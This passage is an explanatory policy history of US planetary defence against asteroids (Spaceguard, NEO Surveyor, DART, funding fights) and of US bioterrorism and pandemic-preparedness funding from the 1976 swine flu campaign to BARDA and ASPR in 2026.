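These figures are less certain than they look, particularly for small objects. In 1908 an asteroid exploded over Tunguska in Siberia and flattened about 2,000 square kilometres of forest. Scientists had long put its diameter at 50 to 75 metres, but one later study suggested 30 to 40. If that study is right, smaller asteroids, which are much more common than larger ones, are more destructive than people had thought.

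### Expected deaths per year

A NASA workshop chaired by Morrison produced the first full estimate of the danger from asteroids. *The Spaceguard Survey* (Morrison, 1992) presented the workshop's plan for a systematic search with telescopes. The name came from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama*, in which a project called Spaceguard watches for asteroids after one has destroyed part of Italy.

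The workshop recommended concentrating on asteroids large enough to cause crop failures worldwide. Figures that Morrison published in 2005, when astronomers had found many more asteroids, show the reasoning. An impact on that scale happens once or twice per million years. Suppose it would kill a quarter of the world's population, which in 2005 meant about 1.6 billion people. The expected number of deaths per year is then

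1.6 billion × (1 to 2) ÷ 1 million = 1,600 to 3,200.

Morrison also put each person's annual risk of dying in an impact at about one in a million, or perhaps a half or a third of that. For 6.5 billion people, that means 6,500 deaths a year, or 2,200 to 3,200 at the lower risks, so the two methods roughly agree. Asteroids smaller than 1 km hit far more often, but most would come down in oceans or thinly populated areas. Their blasts on land account for only a few dozen expected deaths a year.

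A few thousand deaths a year is an unusual average, because in almost every year the actual number is zero. A person who lives to 80 has roughly a 1 in 8,000 chance of being alive when such an impact happens. The figure of a quarter is also a guess, because nobody has ever observed a global crop failure of this kind.

In *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, Morrison (2002) told Congress that policymakers did not need precise estimates of how often impacts happen. Any large asteroid either is or isn't on course to hit the Earth in the next century, and astronomers can find it, calculate its orbit and determine whether it will hit, usually decades ahead.

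### George Brown and the giggle factor

NASA held a workshop on impacts in 1981, but Congress got involved only after the asteroid 1989 FC passed close to the Earth. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, a professional society, then recommended that Congress commission studies. George Brown, a California Democrat with a physics degree who led the House science committee, sponsored the recommendation. In the obituary *Death of US Congressman George E. Brown*, Morrison (1999) called him the strongest supporter of Spaceguard in Congress. The committee told NASA to hold two workshops, one led by Morrison on how to find more asteroids and the other on how to divert or destroy them.

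Advocates complained about the "giggle factor", the tendency to laugh at the subject. At a hearing in March 1993, Brown told colleagues who were new to the subject that scepticism was natural, since no asteroid had ever killed one of their constituents. But Brown argued that Congress had a duty to look at anything that affected citizens' safety, and that diverting a large asteroid would be "one of the most important accomplishments in all of human history". Morrison, who also testified, remembered very little support outside the committee at the time.

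In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter. Astronomers had predicted the collision more than a year in advance, so they were watching from all over the world. The impacts left dark scars, some about as large as the Earth. The comet was an unusual focusing event because it was expected and hurt nobody, but it showed the public that such collisions still happen. That year Brown's committee passed an amendment telling NASA to catalogue, as far as practicable, all threatening asteroids and comets larger than 1 km within ten years.

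NASA asked a group led by Gene Shoemaker, one of the comet's discoverers, for a plan. Its 1995 report proposed a search with fairly small telescopes and modern electronic detectors. The National Research Council says this search would have found 60 to 70% of these objects in a decade. In 1998 Congress directed NASA to find 90% of them within ten years. NASA adopted the goal and opened a small programme office at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California to coordinate the search.

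Little money came with it. The House Appropriations Committee provided $1.6 million for fiscal 1999, which NASA used to award multi-year grants. Later bills left the item out, so NASA had to take the money from other programmes. By 2001 the survey was receiving $3.5 million a year, according to the House Committee on Science's *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2003).

Such sums were enough partly because the Air Force had already developed suitable telescopes for tracking satellites. LINEAR, the most productive search, used these telescopes and accounted for more than half of all discoveries of near-Earth asteroids from 1998 to 2004. Amateur astronomers did much of the follow-up work without pay.

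### A target that NASA could count

The 90% goal was unusually easy to check. Astronomers thought there were roughly 1,100 near-Earth asteroids larger than 1 km, so NASA had to find about 1,000. It had found more than 600 by October 2002. *White House Response on Asteroid Threat* (2010), which reproduces a Space.com article, reports that NASA had found 903 of an estimated 1,050, or 86%, by October 2010. NASA reached 90% in 2011, three years late.

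Finding these asteroids also reduced the risk, because none of them was on course to hit the Earth. Morrison estimated that once the survey was 90% complete, the undiscovered asteroids would account for about 100 expected deaths a year. By the same method, the figure before the survey was about 1,000, somewhat below the range calculated above. By either estimate, a few million dollars a year had removed most of the known danger. Few programmes for rare disasters have achieved anything similar. A better earthquake map, for example, doesn't make earthquakes less likely, and its value becomes visible only when one happens.

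Numerical targets were also useful in Congress. Members could write a percentage and a deadline into law without understanding orbits, and NASA could report a higher percentage found every few years. Meeting such a target can end a programme, but in 2003, with years of the survey left, a NASA study recommended searching for smaller asteroids.

Congress agreed two years later and passed the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act of 2005, which gave NASA until 2020 to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across. The act also made warning of impacts one of NASA's official purposes.

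The case for this second target was weaker. Asteroids 140 metres across are far more numerous and much fainter than 1 km ones, so finding them requires bigger telescopes. They would also kill far fewer people on average. Morrison, who thought the first survey an obvious bargain, wrote that it was "not equally obvious" that the search should go further. A wider search could, however, help protect property. Morrison ranked tsunamis from asteroids that hit the sea as the largest remaining threat to property, though he noted that warnings could save most of the people on the coast. The National Research Council later cautioned that scientists did not yet understand these tsunamis well enough to quantify them reliably.

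### The 2005 target and its missing money

The 2005 act authorised work towards the 140-metre goal, but four years later the National Research Council's committee found that no administration had requested new money for it and that Congress had appropriated none. NASA had studied the options in 2007, assuming that work on new telescopes would begin that October, but the work did not begin. The teams running the three existing searches told the committee that they could not meet the target. The committee also found that the United States was the only country with a working survey.

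NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, told Congress in March 2013 that the agency would miss the deadline by ten years at current budgets. NASA had by then found about 10% of an estimated 13,000 to 20,000 objects, according to Physics Today's *NASA administrator and White House science adviser brief Congress* (2013).

In September 2014 NASA's inspector general, an internal watchdog, published an audit of the programme. It found that one official was running a loose collection of research projects, with no official procedure for warning the rest of the government about an impact. The office's later report, *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), calculated that NASA had found 24% of the 140-metre objects by the time of the first audit and 45% by April 2025. New discoveries alone are unlikely to explain the jump from 10% to 24% in eighteen months. The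 percentage also depends on the estimated total number of these objects, so it changes when that estimate is revised.

Congress, the auditors and NASA's administrator all measured NASA against the same unmet target. NASA could have neglected an order to "improve asteroid detection" much more easily without anybody noticing.

### Chelyabinsk and the new office

On 15 February 2013 an asteroid about 18 metres across exploded 23 km above the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, with an energy of about 400 kilotons of TNT. It injured about 1,500 people, mostly with flying glass, and damaged more than 4,000 buildings. No one had detected it before it entered the atmosphere, although astronomers had predicted a larger asteroid's close pass on the same day.

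The House science committee held a hearing within five weeks of the explosion. But the explosion probably doesn't account for everything that followed, because the administration had proposed more money for the search programme a year earlier. Its budget request for fiscal 2013 included $20.5 million for the programme, up from the $4 million NASA spent in 2009. A likely reason for the increase is that in 2010 Obama had told NASA to send astronauts to an asteroid by 2025, and the agency needed to find a suitable one. Holdren told the committee that the search and the astronaut mission would help each other.

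The plan for an office also predated the Chelyabinsk explosion. A task force of the NASA Advisory Council (2010), an outside group that advises the agency's head, had suggested a Planetary Defense Coordination Office. The inspector general recommended a formal programme in 2014, and NASA officials used this recommendation to justify founding the office in January 2016. The explosion probably helped, since it ended most of the ridicule of asteroid risk, but the inspector general's recommendation was the immediate prompt. Neither of the search targets covered asteroids as small as the one that exploded.

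Since 2016 the office has had the equivalent of about 4.5 full-time staff, spread over seven or eight people, most of whom also do other work. By May 2025 only one full-time civil servant remained, with help from a contractor. Yet the office managed $135.5 million in fiscal 2023. It coordinates other agencies but also pays for an operating programme whose work happens almost entirely outside the office, which makes it hard to classify.

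University teams with telescopes in Arizona and Hawaii look for moving points of light and send their observations to the Minor Planet Center, which collects such data worldwide and computes a first orbit. A group at JPL then calculates a more accurate orbit and the chance of an impact. If an object larger than 10 metres has at least a 1% chance of hitting Earth, the office tells NASA's leaders, who inform the White House, Congress and other agencies.

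One of the office's foreign partners, the European Space Agency, runs its own Planetary Defence Office, which calculates impact risks separately. Two groups endorsed by a United Nations committee link the programmes. The International Asteroid Warning Network, with more than 70 signatories from about 30 countries, shares observations and would issue warnings. Space agencies use the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group to discuss how they might respond in space.

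### A test on an asteroid and a real warning

In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one called Didymos. The Double Asteroid Redirection Test, or DART, shortened the orbit by about half an hour. Because Dimorphos circles another asteroid, astronomers could measure the change from Earth within weeks, and there was no risk of sending it towards us.

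DART was the first demonstration that people can deflect an asteroid. It gave the programme a public test of its remedy, which most offices for rare disasters lack. But DART tested the method on only one asteroid, and others differ in size and structure. A small push also works only if it comes years before the impact.

The warning procedure was tested soon afterwards. In late December 2024 astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4, roughly 60 metres across, and JPL's software identified a possible impact on 22 December 2032. The estimated chance of impact passed 1% in January 2025, so NASA sent notifications, including one to the United Nations. The estimate reached about 3% in February and was negligible a few days later.

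It is normal for the estimated chance of an impact to rise and then collapse, and this does not mean that anyone made a mistake. Early observations leave a wide range of positions where the asteroid might be on the date in question. If that range is 100 Earth-widths long and the Earth lies within it, the chance of impact is about 1%. Better observations might shrink the range to 33 Earth-widths with the Earth still inside, which raises the chance to 3%. Further observations usually leave the Earth outside the range, and the chance drops to zero. Officials who act on such warnings must therefore expect most of the asteroids to miss, and must explain to the public why the chance of impact rose first.

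### Who would carry out a deflection

If the asteroid 2024 YR4 had been on course to hit Earth, someone would have had to take charge of stopping it. In 2008, Congress tried to settle who would be responsible for such a threat. The law, now in the U.S. Code section titled *Developing policy and recommending responsible Federal agency*, gave the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy two years to write a policy for warning agencies of an impending impact and to recommend an agency to protect the country and carry out a deflection.

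The American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank, published a complaint that this never happened. AFPC's *Clarifying the Planetary Defense Mission* accuses five presidential administrations of failing to respond. (That count works only if Obama's two terms are separate administrations.)

The accusation is not literally true, since Holdren replied to Congress on 15 October 2010, exactly two years after the law took effect. The letters set out a chain of warnings in which NASA would alert FEMA and other offices, FEMA would warn state and local officials, and the State Department would tell other countries. But Holdren wrote that the assessment of deflection options was "at an early stage of development and not yet ready for implementation". NASA was to lead further studies. SpacePolicyOnline, a news site, concluded in *White House Specifies Agency Responsibilities for NEO Threats*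 that the larger question of who would be in charge remained open.

Other reporters interpreted the letters differently. Reich's *NASA to lead global asteroid response* described NASA as having a leading part in protecting the world. That description is fair for warning and research, which the letters assigned to NASA, but not for carrying out a deflection.

Four days before the letters went out, Obama signed another law, which told OSTP to assign a responsible agency rather than just recommend one. This version, in the U.S. Code section *Near-Earth object survey and policy with respect to threats posed*, mentions protecting the country but not deflection. In 2013 Holdren told the House committee that the administration was committed to a deflection campaign if one became necessary, but he again didn't name an agency to run it.

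The critic is right on the most important point, though NASA has filled some of the gap in practice. It leads national planning for asteroid defence, it ran DART, and its office has the job of mitigating impacts "when necessary". An administration could reasonably argue against choosing an agency before knowing whether the method would be a spacecraft collision or a nuclear explosion, since a nuclear explosion would involve the Departments of Energy and Defense. With thirty years of warning, there would be plenty of time to decide.

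Until an agency has a duty to deflect asteroids, it has little reason to ask for money to keep a spacecraft ready. If an asteroid were found only a few years before impact, a dispute over who pays and who decides could use up time that a deflection mission needs.

### Weapons scientists and the language of defence

Felicity Mellor, a British scholar of science communication, objected to how scientists had come to think about asteroids. In *Colliding Worlds* (2007), she argued that the astronomers who promoted the threat had met repeatedly with scientists from the Strategic Defense Initiative, the programme President Reagan started in the 1980s to shoot down nuclear missiles, partly from space. Many of the astronomers disliked weapons in space, but they described asteroids in stories about technology saving the world. Mellor thought that such stories require a weapon at the end, and that the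 science of impacts had therefore helped make space weapons seem legitimate.

The historical record gives some support for this. Congress asked for studies of how to find asteroids and how to destroy them at the same time, before anyone had identified one that needed destroying. Air Force telescopes made most of the early discoveries. At the 2002 House hearing, Brigadier General Pete Worden, speaking personally, proposed a larger military role. NASA chose the name "Planetary Defense" for its office rather than naming it after surveys or warnings.

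Most of the money did not go to the weapons laboratories. The National Research Council's committee found in 2009 that the government was spending virtually nothing on ways to stop an asteroid, and the one method NASA has tested since then involves no explosives. If the laboratories hoped that asteroids would replace the Soviet Union as a source of funds, they were disappointed. This doesn't refute Mellor, because budgets don't measure what people came to regard as normal, which was the subject of Mellor's argument. The argument doesn't change the estimates of risk either, since the crater evidence is the same whoever studies it. It is more useful as a warning about who defines a danger when only a few experts are interested in it. In this case the experts were astronomers and weapons scientists, and both groups had something to gain.

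### One telescope and the rest of the budget

The budget has grown enormously since the 1990s, but the figures below do not all cover the same work and are not adjusted for inflation. The figures for 2024 and for 2026 onward come from NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025).

| Fiscal year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | About $1 million | Searches |
| 1999 | $1.6 million | Searches and catalogue |
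| 2001 and 2002 | $3.5 million each | Searches |
| 2009 | $4 million | Search programme |
| 2013 (request) | $20.5 million | Search programme |
| 2023 | $135.5 million | All asteroid defence |
| 2024 | $296.7 million | All asteroid defence |
| 2026 (request) | $304.2 million | All asteroid defence |
| 2027 (projected in 2025) | $346.3 million | All asteroid defence |
| 2028 (projected in 2025) | $81.0 million | All asteroid defence |

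Most of the recent money is for NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope designed to meet the 2005 target. Dark asteroids reflect little sunlight, so ordinary telescopes tend to miss them, but the Sun warms them and they glow in infrared. From space, the telescope can also search closer to the Sun in the sky, where glare hides asteroids from observers on the ground. NEO Surveyor received $90 million of the $135.5 million in 2023 and would have received $266.3 million of the $304.2 million in the 2026 request. That left about $46 million in 2023 and $38 million in the 2026 request for everything else, including searches from the ground.

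NEO Surveyor has struggled for funding within NASA. The asteroid office belongs to the agency's planetary science division, which normally funds missions for what they could discover about the solar system. A telescope meant to protect people is at a disadvantage there, because finding yet another small asteroid is of little scientific interest. In 2021 NASA withheld funds the project had requested, and for 2023 it provided only about half of the $174.2 million needed. The delays raised the estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and moved the launch from 2026 to no later than June 2028.

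The 2025 auditors found the same problem in the office itself. Two internal reviews in 2023 had concluded that it was understaffed and badly placed in the organisation, but neither led to changes. NASA never released one of them because the reviewers expected senior managers to resist it. The auditors made six recommendations, including stable funding for NEO Surveyor and a proper management structure for the office, and NASA agreed with them at least in part.

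Asteroid defence has strong support outside NASA, though weak support inside it. In a 2023 Pew survey, six in ten Americans said that watching for dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for NASA. The Space Review pointed out that only 12% said the same of sending people to the Moon. Members of both parties praised the programme at a House hearing in 2025, SpacePolicyOnline reported in *NASA's Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch*. The Planetary Society, a membership group that campaigns for space science, also gives asteroid defence something closer to organised public support than earthquake research has.

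Congress gave NEO Surveyor $300.0 million for fiscal 2026, more than the administration had requested (The Planetary Society, *You just saved NASA's budget*). For fiscal 2027, the House Appropriations Committee approved at least $283.7 million for the mission while cutting NASA's total science budget by $1.3 billion (*House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*). In November 2026, Senate appropriators proposed a modest increase for NASA science. The two chambers had until 11 December to agree or pass another stopgap funding bill (McKenzie 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*).

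The NEO Surveyor telescope is on schedule. NASA (2026) announced in October that its sunshade, the largest part of the spacecraft, was ready, and managers have been aiming for a launch in late 2027. The telescope should need 10 to 12 years to raise the share of 140-metre objects found to 90%, which would meet the 2005 target in the late 2030s, nearly two decades late.

The programme's budget is projected to fall to $81 million in 2028, mainly because the NEO Surveyor spacecraft will be complete, but that is still about twice what the rest of the programme gets now. NASA has no funded plan for another asteroid-defence mission after NEO Surveyor. In April 2029 Apophis, an asteroid more than 300 metres across, will pass within 20,000 miles of the Earth, close enough to see without a telescope. A NASA spacecraft already in flight could study it. The administration's 2026 budget request proposed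 cancelling that mission, and the House committee's 2027 bill would give it $20 million.

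## Bioterrorism and influenza: how pandemic preparedness got its money, 1997 to 2006

Congress increased the Department of Health and Human Services' (HHS) funding for bioterrorism preparedness from $15.9 million in fiscal 1998 to $173.1 million in fiscal 1999, when it also gave NASA $1.6 million to look for asteroids. Neither bioterrorism nor asteroids had killed anyone in the United States that century. Within seven years, Congress was also providing billions for influenza.

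The table below compares the main requests with what Congress provided. The 1976 figures come from Sencer and Millar's *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). The fiscal 1999 and 2000 figures come from Wright's *Terrorists and biological weapons* (2006), a critical history of how the Clinton administration came to fear bioterrorism.

| Programme | Requested | Appropriated | Main argument |
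|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu vaccination, 1976 | $137 million | $137 million | A virus like that of 1918 might spread within months |
| Drug and vaccine stockpile, fiscal 1999 | $51 million | $51 million | The country lacked medicines for the victims of an attack |
| HHS bioterrorism work, fiscal 2000 | $235 million | $278 million | Government must pay because there is no market |
| HHS response to the anthrax letters, fiscal 2002 | $1.5 billion | $2.9 billion | An attack had happened, and smallpox might be next |
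| Project BioShield, ten years from fiscal 2004 | Almost $6 billion | $5.6 billion | Drug companies needed a guaranteed buyer |
| Pandemic influenza, fiscal 2006 | $7.1 billion | $6.1 billion | Bird flu might start to spread between people |

### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In early 1976 an influenza virus resembling the one that caused the 1918 pandemic infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Nobody under 50 had antibodies to it. The Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public-health agency, had to decide quickly what to do, because vaccine manufacturers had just finished that year's batch of influenza vaccine. They grew it in fertilised hens' eggs, and once they slaughtered the roosters, as they normally did, they could not start again for several months.

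The CDC's director, David Sencer, proposed buying enough vaccine for the whole population. A memo to the health secretary argued that the administration "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Ford agreed and announced the vaccination campaign with Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the inventors of the two polio vaccines.

The manufacturers then refused to release the vaccine unless the government covered them against injury claims. The government gave in, which suggested to many people that something was wrong with the vaccine. Clinics still vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, but investigators found more cases than expected of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Meanwhile, the virus had not spread beyond Fort Dix. Officials suspended the campaign in December, and in February a new health secretary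 dismissed Sencer.

Thirty years later, Sencer and Millar, who had helped run the campaign, still thought it better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. They had reputations to defend, but they conceded that the decision to start vaccinating was open to serious question. One member of the CDC's advisory committee had suggested making and storing the vaccine. That would have avoided the injuries, but more people might have died if the virus had spread faster than clinics could vaccinate.

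The campaign left no standing pandemic programme. According to Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak*, the campaign led to a lasting public backlash against flu vaccination. Health officials had also seen a colleague lose his job over a pandemic that never came.

### Clinton, a thriller and seven experts

In 1997 a bird flu virus called H5N1 infected 18 people in Hong Kong and killed six. The authorities slaughtered more than a million chickens, and the outbreak stopped. It caused some concern in the United States but had little effect there, according to a book published by ABC-CLIO. Fear of terrorism led the United States to fund pandemic preparedness.

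In March 1995 a Japanese cult, Aum Shinrikyo, released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway and killed 12 people. The cult had also tried and failed to use anthrax. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning microbiologist, had been warning about new diseases and biological weapons, and wanted one large civilian research programme to deal with both. He was a policy entrepreneur in Kingdon's sense, because he had a solution ready before most officials had noticed the problem.

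In December 1997 the geneticist Craig Venter recommended Richard Preston's thriller *The Cobra Event* to President Clinton. In the novel, a scientist attacks New York with an engineered virus. The book alarmed Clinton, who asked officials whether such an attack could happen, and a senior Pentagon official called it "theoretically plausible". The novel partly reflected the case that campaigners for biodefence were already making. Preston had taken advice from several of them, including Frank Young, a former head of emergency preparedness at the Public Health Service.

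Richard Clarke, the White House official in charge of counterterrorism, wanted the rest of the government to take bioterrorism seriously. His boss advised him to scare the Cabinet, since departments that weren't worried would spend the money on something else. In March 1998 Clarke gathered about forty senior officials for a secret exercise in which an invented virus spread through California and the Southwest. The officials had little idea how to respond.

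Clinton met seven outside experts on 10 April. Several Cabinet members attended. Young moderated, according to a photograph caption in the National Library of Medicine's *White House Roundtable on Biological Warfare Preparation* (1998). Afterwards, Young suggested that the group ask for about $100 million a year. Lederberg insisted on at least five times as much, and they settled on almost $2 billion over five years, including $420 million for a stockpile of antibiotics and vaccines.

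Wright points out that Lederberg, Young and Venter had helped choose the experts, nearly all of whom agreed about the threat. Some also had business interests in it. Thomas Monath was vice-president of a struggling company that hoped to make smallpox vaccine for the Pentagon, and Venter pressed for federal support for gene sequencing, his own business. Young and Lederberg later joined the scientific board of a company developing a treatment for anthrax. Their advice may still have been sincere, and Lederberg had been giving it for years. But Clinton heard from nobody at the meeting who thought the danger was exaggerated.

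The novel probably mattered less than the story suggests. In *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad* (1999), Clinton said that novelists who imagine the future are sometimes right, but he also cited the Tokyo attack, the World Trade Center and Oklahoma City bombings, and the remains of the Soviet weapons programme. A White House staff member told Wright that Clinton seemed to have made up his mind before the experts arrived.

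### The stockpile and its sceptics

In June 1998 Clinton asked Congress for about $300 million more for defence against chemical and biological terrorism, and Congress provided most of it. The money included the first $51 million for a national stockpile of medicines, which the CDC would run.

The following January, in *Remarks at the National Academy of Sciences* (Clinton, 1999), Clinton explained why the government had to pay for the research. "There is no market for the kinds of things we need to develop", he said, and if the policy succeeded there never would be one. He added that the research would help against natural diseases even if no attack ever came. This argument made the spending easier to defend because it did not depend on the probability of an attack.

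Clarke (1999) wrote in *Finding the right balance against bioterrorism* that HHS had become part of the national security apparatus for the first time. Clarke acknowledged that many people thought the programme exaggerated the threat.

Some of the best-known specialists on terrorism were sceptical. Brian Jenkins of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, argued that the government was planning around America's endless vulnerabilities instead of what terrorists had done or seemed likely to do. One study of 269 reported cases of biological attacks and threats worldwide in the twentieth century had found only five in which terrorists used or tried to use a biological agent. Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists but failed to kill anyone with anthrax. Congress's auditors complained that agencies were spending billions on counterterrorism without a sound assessment of the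 risk.

Jenkins also suspected that terrorists were talking about these weapons because Americans were. There is some evidence for this in a letter of April 1999, which a reporter later found on a computer in Kabul. In it, Osama bin Laden's deputy wrote that al-Qaeda became aware of biological and chemical weapons only when its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

### The anthrax letters

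In September and October 2001, just after the September 11 attacks, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to journalists and senators, and five people died. The anthrax attack was a focusing event by Birkland's definition. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*, which compares policy in the United States and South Korea, treats it and the September 11 attacks as a pair.

Both sides of the earlier debate could claim some support from the letters. Somebody had used a biological weapon, as Lederberg had feared. But another RAND analyst, Bruce Hoffman, had predicted in 1999 that the most likely attack would be small but spread enormous fear. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. If the FBI was right, the attack came from inside the biodefence programme. Expanding biodefence research would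 also give more people access to dangerous germs.

The administration asked for $1.5 billion for HHS that October, partly to buy enough smallpox vaccine for every American, and Congress provided almost twice as much. Officials could spend it quickly because a stockpile and a list of proposals already existed. A new bioterrorism law followed in June 2002, with one vote against it in the House and none in the Senate.

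### How BioShield created a market

A stockpile can only hold products that somebody makes. A company that made drugs or vaccines for anthrax, smallpox or Ebola would have the government as its only customer, and only in an emergency. The government might also force the price down. During the anthrax scare, the health secretary threatened to override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic Cipro, and Bayer cut the price.

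In January 2003 President Bush proposed Project BioShield, under which the government would promise to buy products years before they were ready. Later that year Congress set aside $5.6 billion in a single appropriation meant to last a decade, so companies did not have to worry each year about whether the money would be renewed. Congress did not pass the law establishing the programme until July 2004, by 99–0 in the Senate and 414–2 in the House.

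A promise to buy still left the companies with most of the risk. Suppose a firm must spend $400 million to develop a drug that has a one in four chance of working. To break even on average, it needs a contract worth

$400 million ÷ 0.25 = $1.6 billion

on top of its manufacturing costs. If the government instead pays $300 million of the development cost as the work proceeds, the firm risks only $100 million and needs a contract worth $400 million. The government's average cost is the same either way: a quarter of $1.6 billion, or $300 million plus a quarter of $400 million. But under the first arrangement the firm must raise $400 million itself, and three times out of four it loses everything.

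Large drug companies had better uses for their money, and small ones could not easily absorb such losses. BioShield's first big contract went to VaxGen, a small Californian company, which was to receive $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen ran into technical problems, and HHS cancelled the contract in December 2006 without having received any vaccine.

BioShield also gave suppliers a direct interest in the programme's survival, and they organised. A consortium of biodefence companies formed in 2005 and spent more than $1.8 million on lobbying between 2020 and 2024. When the main preparedness law came up for renewal in 2023, the biotechnology industry's trade association, BIO, supported incentives for developing biodefence products. Biodefence still had no mass movement, which kept it close to May's "policies without publics", but it had companies that would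 notice a cut immediately and could tell their representatives in Congress.

### The return of bird flu

H5N1 reappeared in late 2003 and spread through poultry across much of Asia. By November 2005 it had killed about half of the roughly 120 people known to have caught it. It rarely spread between people, but scientists worried that a mutation could change that.

That summer Bush read *The Great Influenza*, John Barry's history of the 1918 pandemic, and told aides to prepare a national plan. At the end of August Hurricane Katrina hit New Orleans, and the slow federal response made it harder for the administration to ignore warnings about the next disaster. On 1 November Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion.

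Like the story of Clinton and *The Cobra Event*, this one makes the president's reading look more decisive than it was. In June, Senators Barack Obama and Richard Lugar had called for action on pandemic influenza in *The New York Times*, and a few days before Bush's request the Senate had voted for almost $8 billion. The book may well explain Bush's personal interest, but a large sum for influenza was likely that autumn anyway.

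Much of the plan dealt with problems that had troubled the 1976 campaign. The largest item, $2.8 billion, would pay for faster ways of making vaccine in cell cultures, so that production would no longer depend on eggs. The government would also stockpile 20 million doses of H5N1 vaccine. Congress appropriated $3.8 billion in December and $2.3 billion the following June, together 86% of the request. The December law also protected manufacturers from most lawsuits over products used in a declared health emergency, as they had demanded in 1976.

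### The 2006 act

HHS now had several large programmes and no single official in charge of them. In 2005, Senator Richard Burr of North Carolina had proposed an agency to develop vaccines and drugs, and his bill would have exempted the agency from freedom-of-information requests. Burr's next bill became the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which Bush signed on 19 December 2006.

The act created an Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response, who leads what is now the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR). The office's own history, *Never Forget. Always Prepare* (ASPR, 2026), attributes the reforms to the lessons of the 2001 attacks and Hurricane Katrina. ASPR is a dedicated office for health emergencies, but a broad one that also sends medical teams to ordinary disasters.

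Within ASPR, the act set up the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), an operating programme that pays companies while they are still developing a product, to address the weakness that VaxGen had exposed. Congress authorised $1.07 billion for BARDA over fiscal 2006 to 2008 but appropriated only about $100 million in each of the last two years, and it became a large programme later.

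### What the security argument cost

Wright objected that the Clinton administration had redirected public health and biology towards military goals. A 1998 report from the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government, justified new spending partly by its benefits for ordinary health care. But it recommended items such as protective suits, nerve-gas antidotes and drugs for known weapons, few of which public-health officials would have considered high priorities. Paul Pillar, a former deputy head of the CIA's counterterrorism centre, thought the focus on chemical and biological attacks had distorted priorities even within counterterrorism.

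The anthropologist Andrew Lakoff has made the related criticism that preparedness can overlook the poverty and bad health care that make people vulnerable. Traditional public health uses statistics on who is ill to try to improve the health of the population. Preparedness planners instead imagine an emergency, often playing it out in an exercise like Clarke's, to test whether hospitals, laboratories and supply chains would cope.

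Later spending partly supports the critics. Smallpox has infected nobody since 1978, but in 2003 the government tried to vaccinate about half a million health workers against it. Fewer than 40,000 accepted, and local health departments had to set aside other work to run the clinics. When COVID-19 arrived, the stockpile had too few masks. *The New York Times* reported in 2021 that the government had spent nearly half of the stockpile's budget on anthrax vaccine from one company for most of the previous decade.

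Supporters reply that public health would not otherwise have received the money. Experts had been warning about new infectious diseases for years, and Clinton had ordered better disease surveillance in 1996, but little money followed. Then the HHS bioterrorism budget grew elevenfold in one year, to $173.1 million for fiscal 1999. Of that, $62 million went to disease surveillance and other public-health work at the CDC and in local health departments, more than went to the stockpile. Michael Osterholm, Minnesota's chief epidemiologist, told senators that none of the new capacity would be wasted if no attack came.

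This reply is convincing for the late 1990s but less so for 2005, when influenza, a natural disease, received more money in eight months than BioShield did for ten years. By then, though, Congress had been hearing about epidemics as a national security matter for seven years, and HHS had programmes through which to spend the money. BARDA, which grew out of biodefence, also gave companies billions of dollars for COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. Fear of terrorism seems to have helped get programmes started, even though it was a poor guide to what they should buy.

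### ASPR and BARDA in 2026

Congress renewed the 2006 act in 2013 and 2019, each time with changes prompted by recent emergencies, but many of its provisions expired in September 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025). Axios (2024) reported that the next renewal stalled because members disagreed about how to address drug shortages and kept running into budget deadlines. Congress has temporarily extended some provisions in spending bills, and Reiling (2026) wrote in March that the lapse had left many of the act's authorities dependent on these extensions.

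The earthquake programme has also continued after its authorisation expired, but the lapse matters more here because the act gives officials legal powers as well as permission to spend.

Funding has continued, with about $1.8 billion for BARDA and $750 million for the stockpile in fiscal 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*. In July HHS published a plan that would raise BARDA's budget to $13.7 billion in 2027. That figure was the agencies' professional estimate of what they need, and nothing in BARDA's history suggests that Congress will provide it. In August BARDA added $50 million to a competition for drugs that work against whole families of viruses, bringing the total to $150 million (ASPR's *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026)).

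Politics has affected what BARDA can work on more than how much it can spend. In August 2025 HHS cancelled 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth almost $500 million. In April 2026 President Trump nominated Sean Kaufman, who had criticised vaccines, to lead ASPR, an office that exists largely to prepare for pandemics. CIDRAP's *Nominees to lead CDC, pandemic preparedness office move forward* reported that a Senate committee approved the nomination in July only after its chairman received assurances that Kaufman would have no role in vaccine policy. In October ASPR's *HHS Seeks Experts to Help Strengthen the Nation's Health Preparedness* (2026) gave Kaufman's title as principal deputy assistant secretary, which suggests that the full Senate had not yet confirmed him.

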